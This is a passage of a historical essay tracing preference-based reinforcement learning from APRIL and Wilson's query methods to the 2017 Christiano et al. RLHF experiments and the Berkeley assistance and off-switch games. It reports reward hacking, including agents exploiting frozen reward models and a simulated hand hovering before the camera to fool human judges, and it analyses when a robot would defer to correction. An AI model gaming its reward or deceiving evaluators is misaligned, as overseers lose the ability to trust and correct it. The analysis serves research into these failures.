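Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to reduce the number of questions the expert had to answer. Many sets of weights fit a handful of rankings, and the algorithm took all of them into account when it chose the next run to show. Suppose the best run so far is worth 0.5 under every set of weights that still fits. A cautious new run is worth 0.6 under half of them and 0.4 under the rest, while a bold one is worth 1 under half and 0 under the rest. Both average 0.5, but the expert will keep the old run if the new one is worse. The better run of the pair is therefore worth 0.55 on average if the new run is cautious and 0.75 if it is bold, so the robot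 should show the bold one. Averaging over all the weights is too slow in practice, so the algorithm fits one representative set for each possible answer.

APRIL was also tested directly against IRL, which was rare. IRL received a good demonstration at the start, while APRIL received one bit per run, indicating whether the run beat the previous best. In Mountain Car, IRL found an optimal policy after 7 rounds on average, and APRIL caught up after 15. In a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy sets a drug dose each month and the stand-in expert prefers a low total of tumour size and toxicity, IRL needed two rounds and APRIL again about 15. IRL was expected to be faster because it started with a good demonstration, but about 15 yes-or-no judgements were enough to match it, and they require far less of the person. The tests had no human judges, so they give little evidence of how tiring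 or error-prone the rankings would be.

### Short clips and a belief about what the expert wants

Akrour's expert had to watch entire runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), asked for judgements of short snippets instead, which they thought people would find easier. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, and the program tries to work out which one. It goes through these steps:

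1. It picks a starting situation and generates two short runs from it, called a trajectory preference query.
2. The expert says which run is more like the target behaviour.
3. The program updates a probability distribution over all the policies that the expert might have in mind.
4. It uses that distribution to choose the next query, and repeats.

The update relies on a model of how the expert answers. For any candidate policy, the program measures how far each run strays from what that policy would have done, adding up the differences in states and actions. Under this model, the expert probably picks the run that strays less, but may get it wrong when the two totals are close. In the experiments, a gap of 0 between the totals gave a 50% chance of either answer, a gap of 1 gave an 84% chance of the right one, and a gap of 2 gave 98%.

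Suppose only two policies are possible and the program gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the first, run A is closer to the target by 1, and under the second, run B is closer by 1. If the expert picks A, the probability of the first policy rises to 0.84, and a second such answer raises it to 0.97. The real distribution covers policies with up to 100 parameters and has no simple formula, so the program approximates it with random samples, which requires a simulator of the task.

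Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways to choose a query. In query by disagreement, the program draws two policies at random from its current distribution and asks about a starting situation only if they would behave differently enough there for the expert to judge correctly about 95% of the time. The other rule, expected belief change, calculates how much each possible answer would change the distribution, weighted by how likely that answer is. In the two-policy example, either answer to the query above would shift each probability by 0.34. If both policies predicted the same answer to a query, neither probability would shift, and the program would not ask it. Expected belief change takes roughly ten times as long to compute as query by disagreement.

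The four standard tasks were swinging a jointed robot up into a handstand, Mountain Car, balancing a pole on a cart, and balancing a bicycle. Runs lasted 10 to 20 steps, except on the bicycle, where they lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. The expert was a program that had access to a good policy. The learner recovered the target policy in every task, even with randomly chosen queries. In Mountain Car, 50 queries chosen for how much they were expected to change the learner's beliefs did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random policies often behave almost identically and the expert sees no difference between them. In the handstand and bicycle tasks, choosing queries this way barely helped. The bicycle result also depended partly on prior knowledge, since the researchers started every run close to upright.

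Wilson and colleagues already use two features of RLHF, pairs of short clips and an explicit allowance for wrong answers. But they infer a policy directly instead of learning a reward model, so an RL agent has no learned reward to train against and no way to do better than the policy the expert has in mind.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) kept the learned scoring formula and added a model of the judge's mistakes. In this model, the judge is always right when two runs differ in value by more than a margin. Below that margin, the chance of a right answer falls steadily to 50% as the difference shrinks to zero. With a margin of 1, the judge is right 75% of the time when the difference is 0.5. The margin is unknown, so the program treats a range of margins as equally likely.

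On the bicycle this took 15 interactions, compared with about 20 for Wilson's method, and on the pole it took 2, compared with about 15. Akrour and colleagues attributed the bicycle result to learning a score for behaviour, which has about a fifth as many parameters as the policy. They also trained a real robot, the 58-centimetre humanoid Nao, to reach a target position such as a raised hand. That took 10 interactions when the problem had 13 states and 24 interactions when it had 20 states.

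Their oddest finding came from a 25-state grid with a simulated user. The user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's competence, because the program then learned more slowly and showed poorer runs that were harder to tell apart. The experiments never included a program that overestimated its user, which is the case that worries people about robots that misread humans.

### With no numbers, and with more of them

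In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) argued that many rewards are arbitrary, citing a medical application of RL in which researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60. Their framework, which grew out of the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues, replaces rewards with an ordering of runs. One run may be better than another, equally good, or not comparable, as when one treatment shrinks the tumour more but the other does less damage.

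They then had to compare policies, each of which can produce different runs with different probabilities. Suppose that with treatment A, 60% of patients are cured, 30% stay chronically ill and 10% die, while with treatment B the figures are 50%, 30% and 20%. A is better under any scores that rank a cure above chronic illness and chronic illness above death, because it gives a higher chance of both cure and survival. Treatment C cures 70%, and the other 30% die. It gives a higher chance of a cure than A but a lower chance of survival, so the ordering alone doesn't settle which is better. If a cure scores 10 and chronic illness 2, A is better only if death scores below −2. Ordinary RL always gives an answer here, but the answer depends on made-up scores.

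Their algorithm learns to rank the available actions in each situation. It tries pairs of actions in simulation, sees which leads to better results, and trains on every clear difference. The method it extends learns only from situations where one action beats all the others. In a pole-balancing task with nine actions, the older method could use 27% of the sampled situations, while the ranking method could use 78%. To keep the comparison fair, the preferences in this test came from ordinary numerical rewards, not human judgments.

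Fürnkranz and colleagues argued for qualitative feedback and gave a formal account of it, but RLHF used only the argument. Unlike the formal account, RLHF converts people's comparisons back into a single number, and so assumes that any two behaviours can be ranked.

In *Score-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Piot and colleagues (2016) ask an expert to score each complete run. Their algorithm then finds the per-step rewards whose sums best match those scores. The runs don't have to be good, so an expert can score old logs from a system already in use. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on a spoken dialogue system. Like RLHF, it fits a reward function to human judgements and then computes a policy from it, but its reward model is a simple weighted sum of features.

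### Where this work meets Berkeley's

This research had several points of contact with Berkeley's before 2016, although the third account of RLHF's origin treats the two as separate lines. Most of these papers present Russell's early work as something to improve on. Akrour and colleagues, in 2011 and 2012, and Wilson and colleagues all cite his 2000 paper with Ng on IRL and object that it needs an expert who can perform the task. Akrour and colleagues described their own method, in which the robot demonstrates and the expert only judges better or worse, as a variant of inverse optimal control, a close relative of IRL. El Asri and colleagues kept IRL in the name of their method. Russell had therefore influenced this research by supplying a problem and a point of contrast, whether or not his later theory influenced RLHF.

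Ideas also spread through statistics. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) restated IRL as a problem of eliciting someone's preferences and inferred a probability distribution over those preferences from observed behaviour. This generalised earlier Bayesian versions of IRL. A reader could easily have seen demonstrations and answers to questions as two sources of evidence about the same hidden preferences.

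The closest contact is through Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University, who wrote the 2012 query paper with Wilson. They also wrote *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* with Natarajan and Judah, first presented in 2007 and published in full in 2014. In its hidden-goal model, a machine observes what a person does, updates its estimate of the person's goal, and takes actions that seem likely to help, such as opening a door the person is probably heading for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this model a special case of their assistance game.

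By 2012 one group had written about a machine that helps a person whose goal it has to infer, and about a machine that asks a person to compare clips so that it can infer the goal better. The group doesn't seem to have thought of these as one project. The paper on comparison queries cites Ng and Russell but not the group's own model of assistance.

Reward uncertainty in a broad sense was also common by then. Wilson's program kept a distribution over policies, APRIL considered every scoring formula consistent with the rankings, and both used the uncertainty to decide what to ask. APRIL's rule has the same form as the one in the off-switch game. In the game, waiting for the human is worth the average of the larger of the action's value and 0. In APRIL, showing a new run is worth the average of the larger of the new run's value and the value of the best run so far. Akrour and colleagues took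 their rule from research on recommender systems, which learn a shopper's tastes by offering choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues related theirs to the value of information in decision theory. The similarity is good evidence that the two rules share an origin, but not that either group borrowed from the other.

The assistance game added a human who anticipates the machine's response. In the paperclip game, the human chooses what to make with the robot's reply in mind, whereas Wilson's expert answers each question without considering how the machine will interpret the answer. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2014 that partners cooperate better when each has a model of the other, but only their computer had one. Anyone who wanted to learn rewards from comparisons in 2017, even with a program that chose its questions under uncertainty, could have found the methods they needed in this literature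 without reading the Berkeley paper.

### The releases of 2017

Several groups published learning from human feedback, or from a simulation of it, within about six months:

| First release | Work | Feedback | What learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Kreutzer and colleagues | Simulated rating of one translation | A translation system, directly |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Choice between two clips | A neural reward model, then an RL agent |
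| July 2017 | Sadigh and colleagues | Choice between two trajectories | Weights in a reward function |
| July 2017 | Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated rating of one translation | A translation system, directly |
| September 2017 | *Deep TAMER* (2017) | Ratings during play | A neural model of the trainer's ratings |

The translation researchers were the first of these to work with text. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler assumed that a user rates one translation without supplying the correct one. The system raised the probability of translations that scored well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber set up the same problem and distorted the ratings to imitate human ones, for instance by making them noisier or coarser. In both papers,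 the ratings came from comparing the output with a reference translation. Both used the ratings directly as the reward, without first training a separate reward model, so they would have needed a new rating for every translation they trained on.

In the July paper on trajectories, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia of Berkeley had people compare two ways of driving a simulated car. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, and the program keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It constructs each pair of trajectories so that either answer will rule out as many sets of weights as possible. If 100 sets remain, a question that splits them 50/50 is sure to eliminate 50, while one that splits them 90/10 may eliminate only 10. Because people make mistakes, the program treats weights that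 conflict with an answer as less likely instead of discarding them.

Dragan had co-written the assistance-game paper the year before, so the Berkeley preference-learning paper looks like the natural next step from that theory towards comparisons. It came out a month after the OpenAI and DeepMind experiments, and because conference papers take months to review, the two teams were probably working at the same time. The timing counts against the idea that the OpenAI and DeepMind paper came from Berkeley's preference learning, but it does not rule out influence from the 2016 theory or from conversations with people who were working on both. Researchers in robotics still use the Bayesian method. In *CRED* (2026), a program updates a distribution over reward weights after each choice between two trajectories, selects the next question that should be most informative, and also designs the environment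 in which the trajectories take place.

*Deep TAMER* replaced the simple model in TAMER, the oldest of these methods, with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen minutes. All nine agents matched or beat their trainer's average score. *Deep TAMER* appeared three months after the 2017 paper, too late to influence it, but the original TAMER had been available since 2009.

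## The 2017 experiments on human preference comparisons

By early 2017, other researchers had already learned reward functions from rankings, used comparisons between pairs of short clips, and modelled judges who make mistakes. They mostly worked on small problems and often relied on hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to extend this approach to agents that learn to play video games from images or control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

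### How the loop runs

The method trains both a policy, which picks the agent's actions from what it observes, and a reward model, each of them a neural network. The agent's practice, the person's comparisons and the fitting of the reward model run asynchronously, without waiting for one another.

The rewards change while the agent learns, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. These methods repeatedly adjust the policy slightly to make actions that earned more than expected more likely.

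The clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games. For each pair, the person could choose either clip, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded the pairs that the person couldn't judge.

The researchers asked for comparisons more often at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained agent. The rate then fell, reaching half its starting value after two million frames. This gave the agent a usable reward model early on and left some comparisons for behaviour that emerged later.

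The agent might also have picked up the goal without human feedback, because many simulations end when the robot falls over and Atari games show the score on the screen. The researchers removed the early endings and blacked out the score so that the comparisons were the agent's only guide to the goal.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to what a person will pick. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the model gives to every step of clip 1, and R₂ the same for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

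exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when clip 1 is ahead by 1, 88% when it is ahead by 2, and 95% when it is ahead by 3.

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). Each player has a positive strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. A reward can be negative, but its exponential is always positive, so it can serve as a strength. Today's Elo chess ratings use a closely related model.

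One argument for the model is that it makes odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues describe how Good derived the Bradley–Terry formula from this requirement in 1955.

The requirement is also a strong assumption about people. Someone might prefer a fast run to a graceful one, a graceful one to a steady one, and a steady one to a fast one, and no set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, report that statisticians have questioned even a looser condition that the formula satisfies. Under that condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

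A chess player keeps a rating from game to game, but most clips in RLHF appear in only one comparison. Fang and colleagues describe RLHF as the special case in which items have no persistent strength of their own and a function computes their scores from their features. That function, the reward model, can therefore score clips that nobody has judged.

The comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward for every step changes no prediction, because both clips in a pair have the same number of steps. The choices can therefore show which behaviour is better but not whether any of it is good. The added constant would matter if an agent could end an episode early, since the agent would prolong the episode if every step earned a positive reward and cut it short if every step earned a negative one. With early endings removed, the constant does not affect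 which behaviour is best, and Christiano and colleagues shifted the average reward to zero.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose the rewards add up to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.2 for clip 2. The exponentials are 3.32 and 1.22, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 3.32 / 4.54 = 0.731.

Christiano and colleagues then allow for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random. The probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

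Training adjusts the reward model to minimize its cross-entropy loss, summed over the recorded comparisons. For a single choice, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model gave clip 1 a probability of 0.708 and clip 2 a probability of 0.292, the loss is −ln 0.708, or about 0.345, when the person picks clip 1, and −ln 0.292, or about 1.23, when the person picks clip 2. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, about 0.79. After a vote for clip 1, training raises the rewards for what happens in clip 1 and lowers them for what happens in clip 2.

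The allowance for random answers barely changes this example, but it matters for obvious pairs. Suppose clip 1 is ahead by 10 and the person hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula the loss is 10, and the network changes a lot in response. With the 10% allowance, the loss from any one answer can't exceed about 3, and this answer pulls on the network less than a thousandth as strongly. Christiano and colleagues included the allowance because people slip at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. A programmer who reproduced the work independently on GitHub couldn't at first see how to add the allowance so that it would affect training, and left it out. Agents still learned to play Pong from simulated choices and to drive level with other cars in the racing game Enduro from human choices.

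### Choosing which clips to show

The system trains an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The agent's reward is the average of their rescaled outputs.

The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and picks the ones on which the three models disagree most. Suppose they give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. Whichever clip the person prefers, at least one model will have been badly wrong, so the answer is informative. If all three give it 50%, they agree that the pair is a toss-up, and the program favors other pairs.

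Christiano and colleagues called this "a crude approximation". They wrote that a program would ideally estimate how useful each answer was likely to be, as Akrour's group had done in 2012, but they left that to future work.

### Eight simulated robots

The first tests used eight standard tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged robot hop or a four-legged one walk. These tasks come with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agents that learned from comparisons and used to grade them. They compared ordinary RL on the true reward with training on 700 comparisons by people and training on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

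The people comparing clips were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per pair, so 700 pairs took under an hour. The researchers told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and spelled out what that meant for each robot. For the hopper, the middle of the robot should move to the right, and in a near-tie the clip with the higher hopper wins. The reward model was therefore learning the researchers' goal through the contractors' choices.

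With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human judgements were typically only a little less effective than simulated ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient. On the four-legged Ant task, human judgements did better than simulated ones. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the Ant stood upright, and this instruction helped training more than the similar bonus in the hand-written reward.

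These comparisons between human and simulated judgements are weak evidence about any single task. Each curve for simulated judgements averages five runs, while each human curve shows only one, and RL results can vary greatly between runs. An author supplied the judgements for two of the eight tasks because time was short.

With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the comparisons were based only on the true reward and carried less information. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a true reward, which makes the task easier to learn. A referee for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The conference version also names the relative scale of the rewards and a term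 that encourages exploration as possible causes.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder, and people judged 5,500 pairs for each. The contractors first had to play the game themselves for five minutes.

Agents trained on simulated judgements matched or came close to ordinary RL on Pong and BeamRider, even with only 3,300 judgements. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close, but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, though they improved a good deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders. On most games, agents trained on human judgements did about as well as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the same number of simulated ones, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer. The human curves again come from single runs, while the others are averages of three.

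Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, was the clearest failure. The agent that learned from people never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of Qbert might be too confusing to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly than in the paper that the method "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout.

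*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same two laboratories, points to another cause. The researchers started the agent off with recordings of an expert playing. On Qbert, it did better with these recordings and 1,100 simulated judgements than with 6,800 judgements and no recordings. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game where points are rare and hard to find, the agent made no progress from judgements alone. A person can only choose between things the agent has already tried, so if it never finds anything good, it learns little from the comparisons.

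Human judgements did best on Enduro, in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent acting at random seldom overtakes any, so ordinary RL has almost nothing to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards the next car, and the agent trained on their judgements beat the RL algorithm that the researchers used for comparison. This kind of help isn't reliable, however. Ibarz and colleagues' human judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be making progress, and in some games this trapped it in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

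### Teaching a backflip

For the tasks above, a reward function already existed. The researchers also tried goals for which nobody had one, and gave the judgements themselves:

- The one-legged Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.
- The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
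- A car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it.

For comparison, OpenAI researchers also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand. This took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. It was one attempt at one task, and someone who had written many reward functions might have been quicker. But a backflip suits learning from human preferences because it is easy to recognise and hard to define in terms of joint speeds and angles.

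The same announcement describes a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. The human evaluators approved because it looked as though the robot was grasping the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the image to help people judge depth, but this fixed only the problem that had been noticed.

### What mattered and what didn't

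Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using simulated judgements.

The most instructive result came from collecting all the judgements at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play in endless rallies. The early clips show only bad play, and as the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. Leike and colleagues explained that the reward model can overestimate the reward in these situations, and the agent then pursues the overestimated rewards. When judgements arrive throughout training, someone sees the strange behaviour and prefers other clips to it.

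Later experiments back this up, as reward hacking persisted only when the human judgements had stopped. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games, the new agents did much worse than the originals because they found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their real score fell.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found something similar with a simulated cheetah. The more the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran, but the worse a new agent did when trained on the finished reward model. They attribute this to the comparisons having become nearly all between good runs, which left the model with little useful guidance for an untrained agent. They argue that a method has not really learned a reward function if its rewards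 work only for the agent trained alongside them. On that view, the 2017 method is closer to guiding one agent's training than to working out what a person wants. Their experiments used simple simulations and simulated judges, so it is unclear how far this holds elsewhere.

Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement was disappointing, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice and dropped the method, partly because it slowed the system down. The GitHub reproduction also worked better with random clips, and its author wondered whether choosing by disagreement selects strange examples at the expense of common ones.

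Later results for uncertainty-based selection are more favourable, but mixed. In *PEBBLE* (2021), a more efficient version of the method, choosing clips by uncertainty helped a four-legged robot but made no difference for simpler ones. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, still use the 2017 formula and loss, choose pairs at random by default, and report only a modest gain from the alternative. With language models, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, let an ensemble decide which prompts needed an outside judgement and had it label the rest. With the same number of outside judgements, their models improved more than models trained with three rival methods, but the outside judge was a reward model, not a person.

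This bears on the Berkeley account because the ensemble is the only part of the 2017 algorithm that measures uncertainty about what people want. The algorithm worked about as well, and sometimes better, when it chose its questions without using that information. The ensemble may have helped in another way. In one of McKinney and colleagues' simulations, averaging five models removed the abnormally high rewards that a single model gave to unfamiliar situations, and new agents could then learn from the averaged rewards.

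The researchers also tested single frames and clips of different lengths. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much less from single frames than from clips, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame. Human judges took a while just to understand a very short clip, while the time they spent on longer clips grew roughly in line with length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way.

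The researchers also replaced the comparisons with exact scores for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that scores were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. The scores came from a simulated judge and were free of the errors people make. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people gave them far more consistently than they gave scores, which fits Knox and Stone's earlier suspicion that trainers' standards drift.

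### What it cost

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training one Atari agent. Computing came to about $25, since training took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics chip that cost about $700 a month. The 5,000 human judgements took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage.

The researchers concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further would bring diminishing returns. Even if the judgements were free, the total cost would fall only from $61 to $25. This estimate leaves out failed runs, the contractors' training and the researchers' own time, but including them would not change the conclusion that human feedback was no longer the overwhelming expense.

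Sources differ on how much of the agent's behaviour people had to watch. The paper's abstract gives less than 1%, while the conference's listing and DeepMind's announcement give about 0.1%. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 of 50 million steps, or about 0.5%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, about 1% of the robot's 70 hours of practice. The 0.1% figure therefore seems too low, but either share is far less than people would have had to watch to rate every step.

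### What the paper claimed as new

Christiano and colleagues credited Akrour's group with the basic approach and wrote that their way of asking for judgements "closely follows" Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They claimed to provide the first evidence that such methods could scale up economically to the most advanced RL systems of the time.

Scaling up required changes to the method. Akrour's experts compared whole runs, but the 2017 team used short clips, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Wilson's program could start both runs from the same situation. A complicated game or robot doesn't allow this, so the 2017 judges had to compare clips that began in different situations. The team also replaced weighted sums of hand-picked features with neural networks, so they needed ensembles, precautions against overfitting, and judgements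 spread throughout training.

The three NIPS reviewers disagreed about how significant this was. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones, without any major difficulties. Another found the contribution "rather incremental" next to 2016 work on preference-based RL by Wirth and colleagues, and hesitated to accept a paper whose main advance was using a neural network and harder tasks. The third wanted the paper accepted and predicted that it would get a lot of attention.

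OpenAI also released code for the method, which it described in *Gathering human feedback*. The code included a reward model that could be plugged into any agent and a web page where people could compare clips. Without the agents, it was fewer than 1,000 lines of Python.

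## Whether the 2017 method is an instance of the Berkeley theory

Christiano and colleagues connect their work to the Berkeley theory in three sentences. After crediting Akrour's group and Wilson's, they write that their method could also be seen as "a specific instance" of the assistance game, one in which the human can take part only by stating preferences. If that is right, RLHF might seem to be applied Berkeley theory.

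The three sentences appear in the preprint, but Christiano and colleagues left them out of the version in the NIPS proceedings, whose main text never mentions the game. The most likely reason is space, since the conference version also drops a comparison with Elo ratings and a discussion of other experiments with live human trainers. The researchers kept the comparisons with similar algorithms (Akrour, Wilson and TAMER). This choice is weak evidence about influence, because reviewers ask how a new algorithm differs from its rivals and seldom ask which framework it belongs to.

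### Fitting the method into the game

The definition of an assistance game has a slot for each player's actions, for the human's hidden preferences θ, and so on. The 2017 method fills nearly all of them:

| Assistance game | 2017 method |
|---|---|
| World states | States of the simulator or video game, plus the clips on the judge's screen |
| Robot's actions | Joint movements or joystick moves, plus the choice of clips to show |
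| Human's actions | Left, right, tie, can't tell |
| θ, what the human wants | Weights of a neural network that would reproduce the human's judgements |
| Shared reward | The reward that this network gives to each step |
| Prior over θ | Nothing explicit |

The person's answers never move the robot, but the game allows that because the rule for the next state can ignore her action. She doesn't have to know any network weights either, because θ only labels which preferences she has. The mapping does require that some setting of the network's weights matches her preferences. Christiano and colleagues make a similar assumption when they measure performance. They suppose that a hidden reward function generates the person's preferences, so that she prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward.

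The 2017 method and the Berkeley theory also use matching formulas for human error. In "The Off-Switch Game", posted seven months before the 2017 preprint, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a fallible human who lets the robot go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing a clip worth U over a clip worth 0. The match can be explained without borrowing, since Christiano and colleagues attribute their formula to Bradley and Terry and to the choice rules of Luce and Shepard, all from the 1950s.

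So the remark correctly describes the situation the researchers set up. A human knows what she wants, the machine isn't given this information, and her choices provide evidence of it. But the algorithm may not do what the theory recommends in that situation, just as a program that makes random chess moves plays a two-player game without applying game theory.

### What the algorithm leaves out

A robot in an assistance game starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it after everything the human does. The 2017 method instead searches for the reward-model weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose only two reward functions are possible, and one gives the recorded choices a probability of 0.40 and the other 0.36. The 2017 method would keep only the first. A Bayesian robot that started with equal probabilities would assign them 53% and 47%, and might well ask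 the human another question. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the Bayesian update and classes the 2017 method among those that compute only the best-fitting weights. Jeon and her coauthors add that the full update is often intractable, and it is intractable for a large neural network.

The 2017 algorithm penalises the squares of the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to starting from a bell-curve prior centred on zero. But the researchers adjusted the penalty to keep the error on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training comparisons. This guards against overfitting and isn't based on what people are likely to want. Training still ends with one set of weights per model rather than a distribution over weights.

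The ensemble is a better candidate, since disagreement among its models is a rough measure of uncertainty. But that disagreement affects only the choice of clips, because the agent receives just the average of their predictions.

The Berkeley theory recommends averaging for a robot that has nothing more to learn, like the one making office supplies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in "The Off-Switch Game" that replacing a distribution with its average is harmless only when the agent can't learn more. The 2017 agent gets new comparisons throughout training, but it always acts as if it had nothing more to learn.

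Averaging matters for the off switch because it removes the disagreement between models that would give a robot reason to defer to a human. Suppose the three models value some action at +1, +1 and −0.5. The agent receives only the average, 0.5. If a robot instead treated the three values as equally likely, it would expect 0.5 from acting immediately and about 0.67 from waiting for a reliable human, who would block the action in the bad case. Waiting would still be worth about 0.63 if the human made the wrong call 5% of the time. A robot certain that the value is 0.5 expects only 0.475 from waiting for the same person, so it acts.

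The 2017 agents had no off switch they could disable and no option to wait, so in practice they neither deferred to people nor resisted them. People could correct them because the researchers kept collecting judgements. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the people running the training and lasts only as long as they keep judging, whereas the Berkeley theory aimed for a machine that would itself have an incentive to accept correction.

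### A judge who doesn't teach

The 2017 method models the human as a noisy judge, whereas in an assistance game she is a player with plans of her own.

Suppose the table-cleaning robot shows a person two clips. In one it wipes quickly and bumps a plastic cup, and in the other it wipes slowly and steers round the cup. She thinks the quick clip is slightly better, worth 1 against 0.8, since plastic doesn't break. But tomorrow there will be crystal on the table. If she understands how the robot learns, she should pick the slow clip, as the human in the office-supplies example gives up a little to teach a better lesson. The 2017 formula gives her a 45% chance of picking the slow clip even without any intention to teach, so her choice only shifts the estimated rewards towards slow wiping. A robot that expected to be taught could infer that she wants care around cups in general.

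The contractors in the 2017 study couldn't have planned their answers like this, because they knew nothing about the algorithm. But they did something close to teaching when they rewarded progress towards the next car in Enduro, and the method treated that progress as what they wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theory already covered methods of this kind. They treat several versions of IRL, including those with a noisy expert, as a robot's best response to one fixed human policy, and their office-supplies example shows that this pairing is not always optimal. By that classification, the 2017 method could at best be a good response to a particular judge, and it falls short of that because the agent doesn't plan for the judge's future answers. Their conclusion also contrasts the robot in their game with one that estimates the human's reward function and adopts it as its own. The 2017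 agent is much closer to the latter, although it doesn't risk wanting coffee for itself, because the people were judging the robot's behaviour.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which Shane Legg co-wrote after co-writing the 2017 paper, compares several proposals using diagrams whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. It describes the assistance game as closely related to reward modelling, the general approach to which the 2017 method belongs, provided the human's actions are read as feedback data. However, in the game the human's preferences determine the reward directly, whereas in reward modelling they affect it only through the feedback. The machine in the game never sees the reward, and may not know how well it did even when the episode is over.

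This also lets a machine score well by corrupting the feedback. The simulated hand that hovered between the object and the camera got approval for a grasp that never happened, and its reward model then rewarded it for hovering there. In an assistance game the same trick would gain the robot nothing, because the person's true reward for an ungrasped object stays at zero. This advantage depends on the robot's model of people, however. A robot that believed people could not be fooled would infer from the approval that the person wanted the hand in front of the camera.

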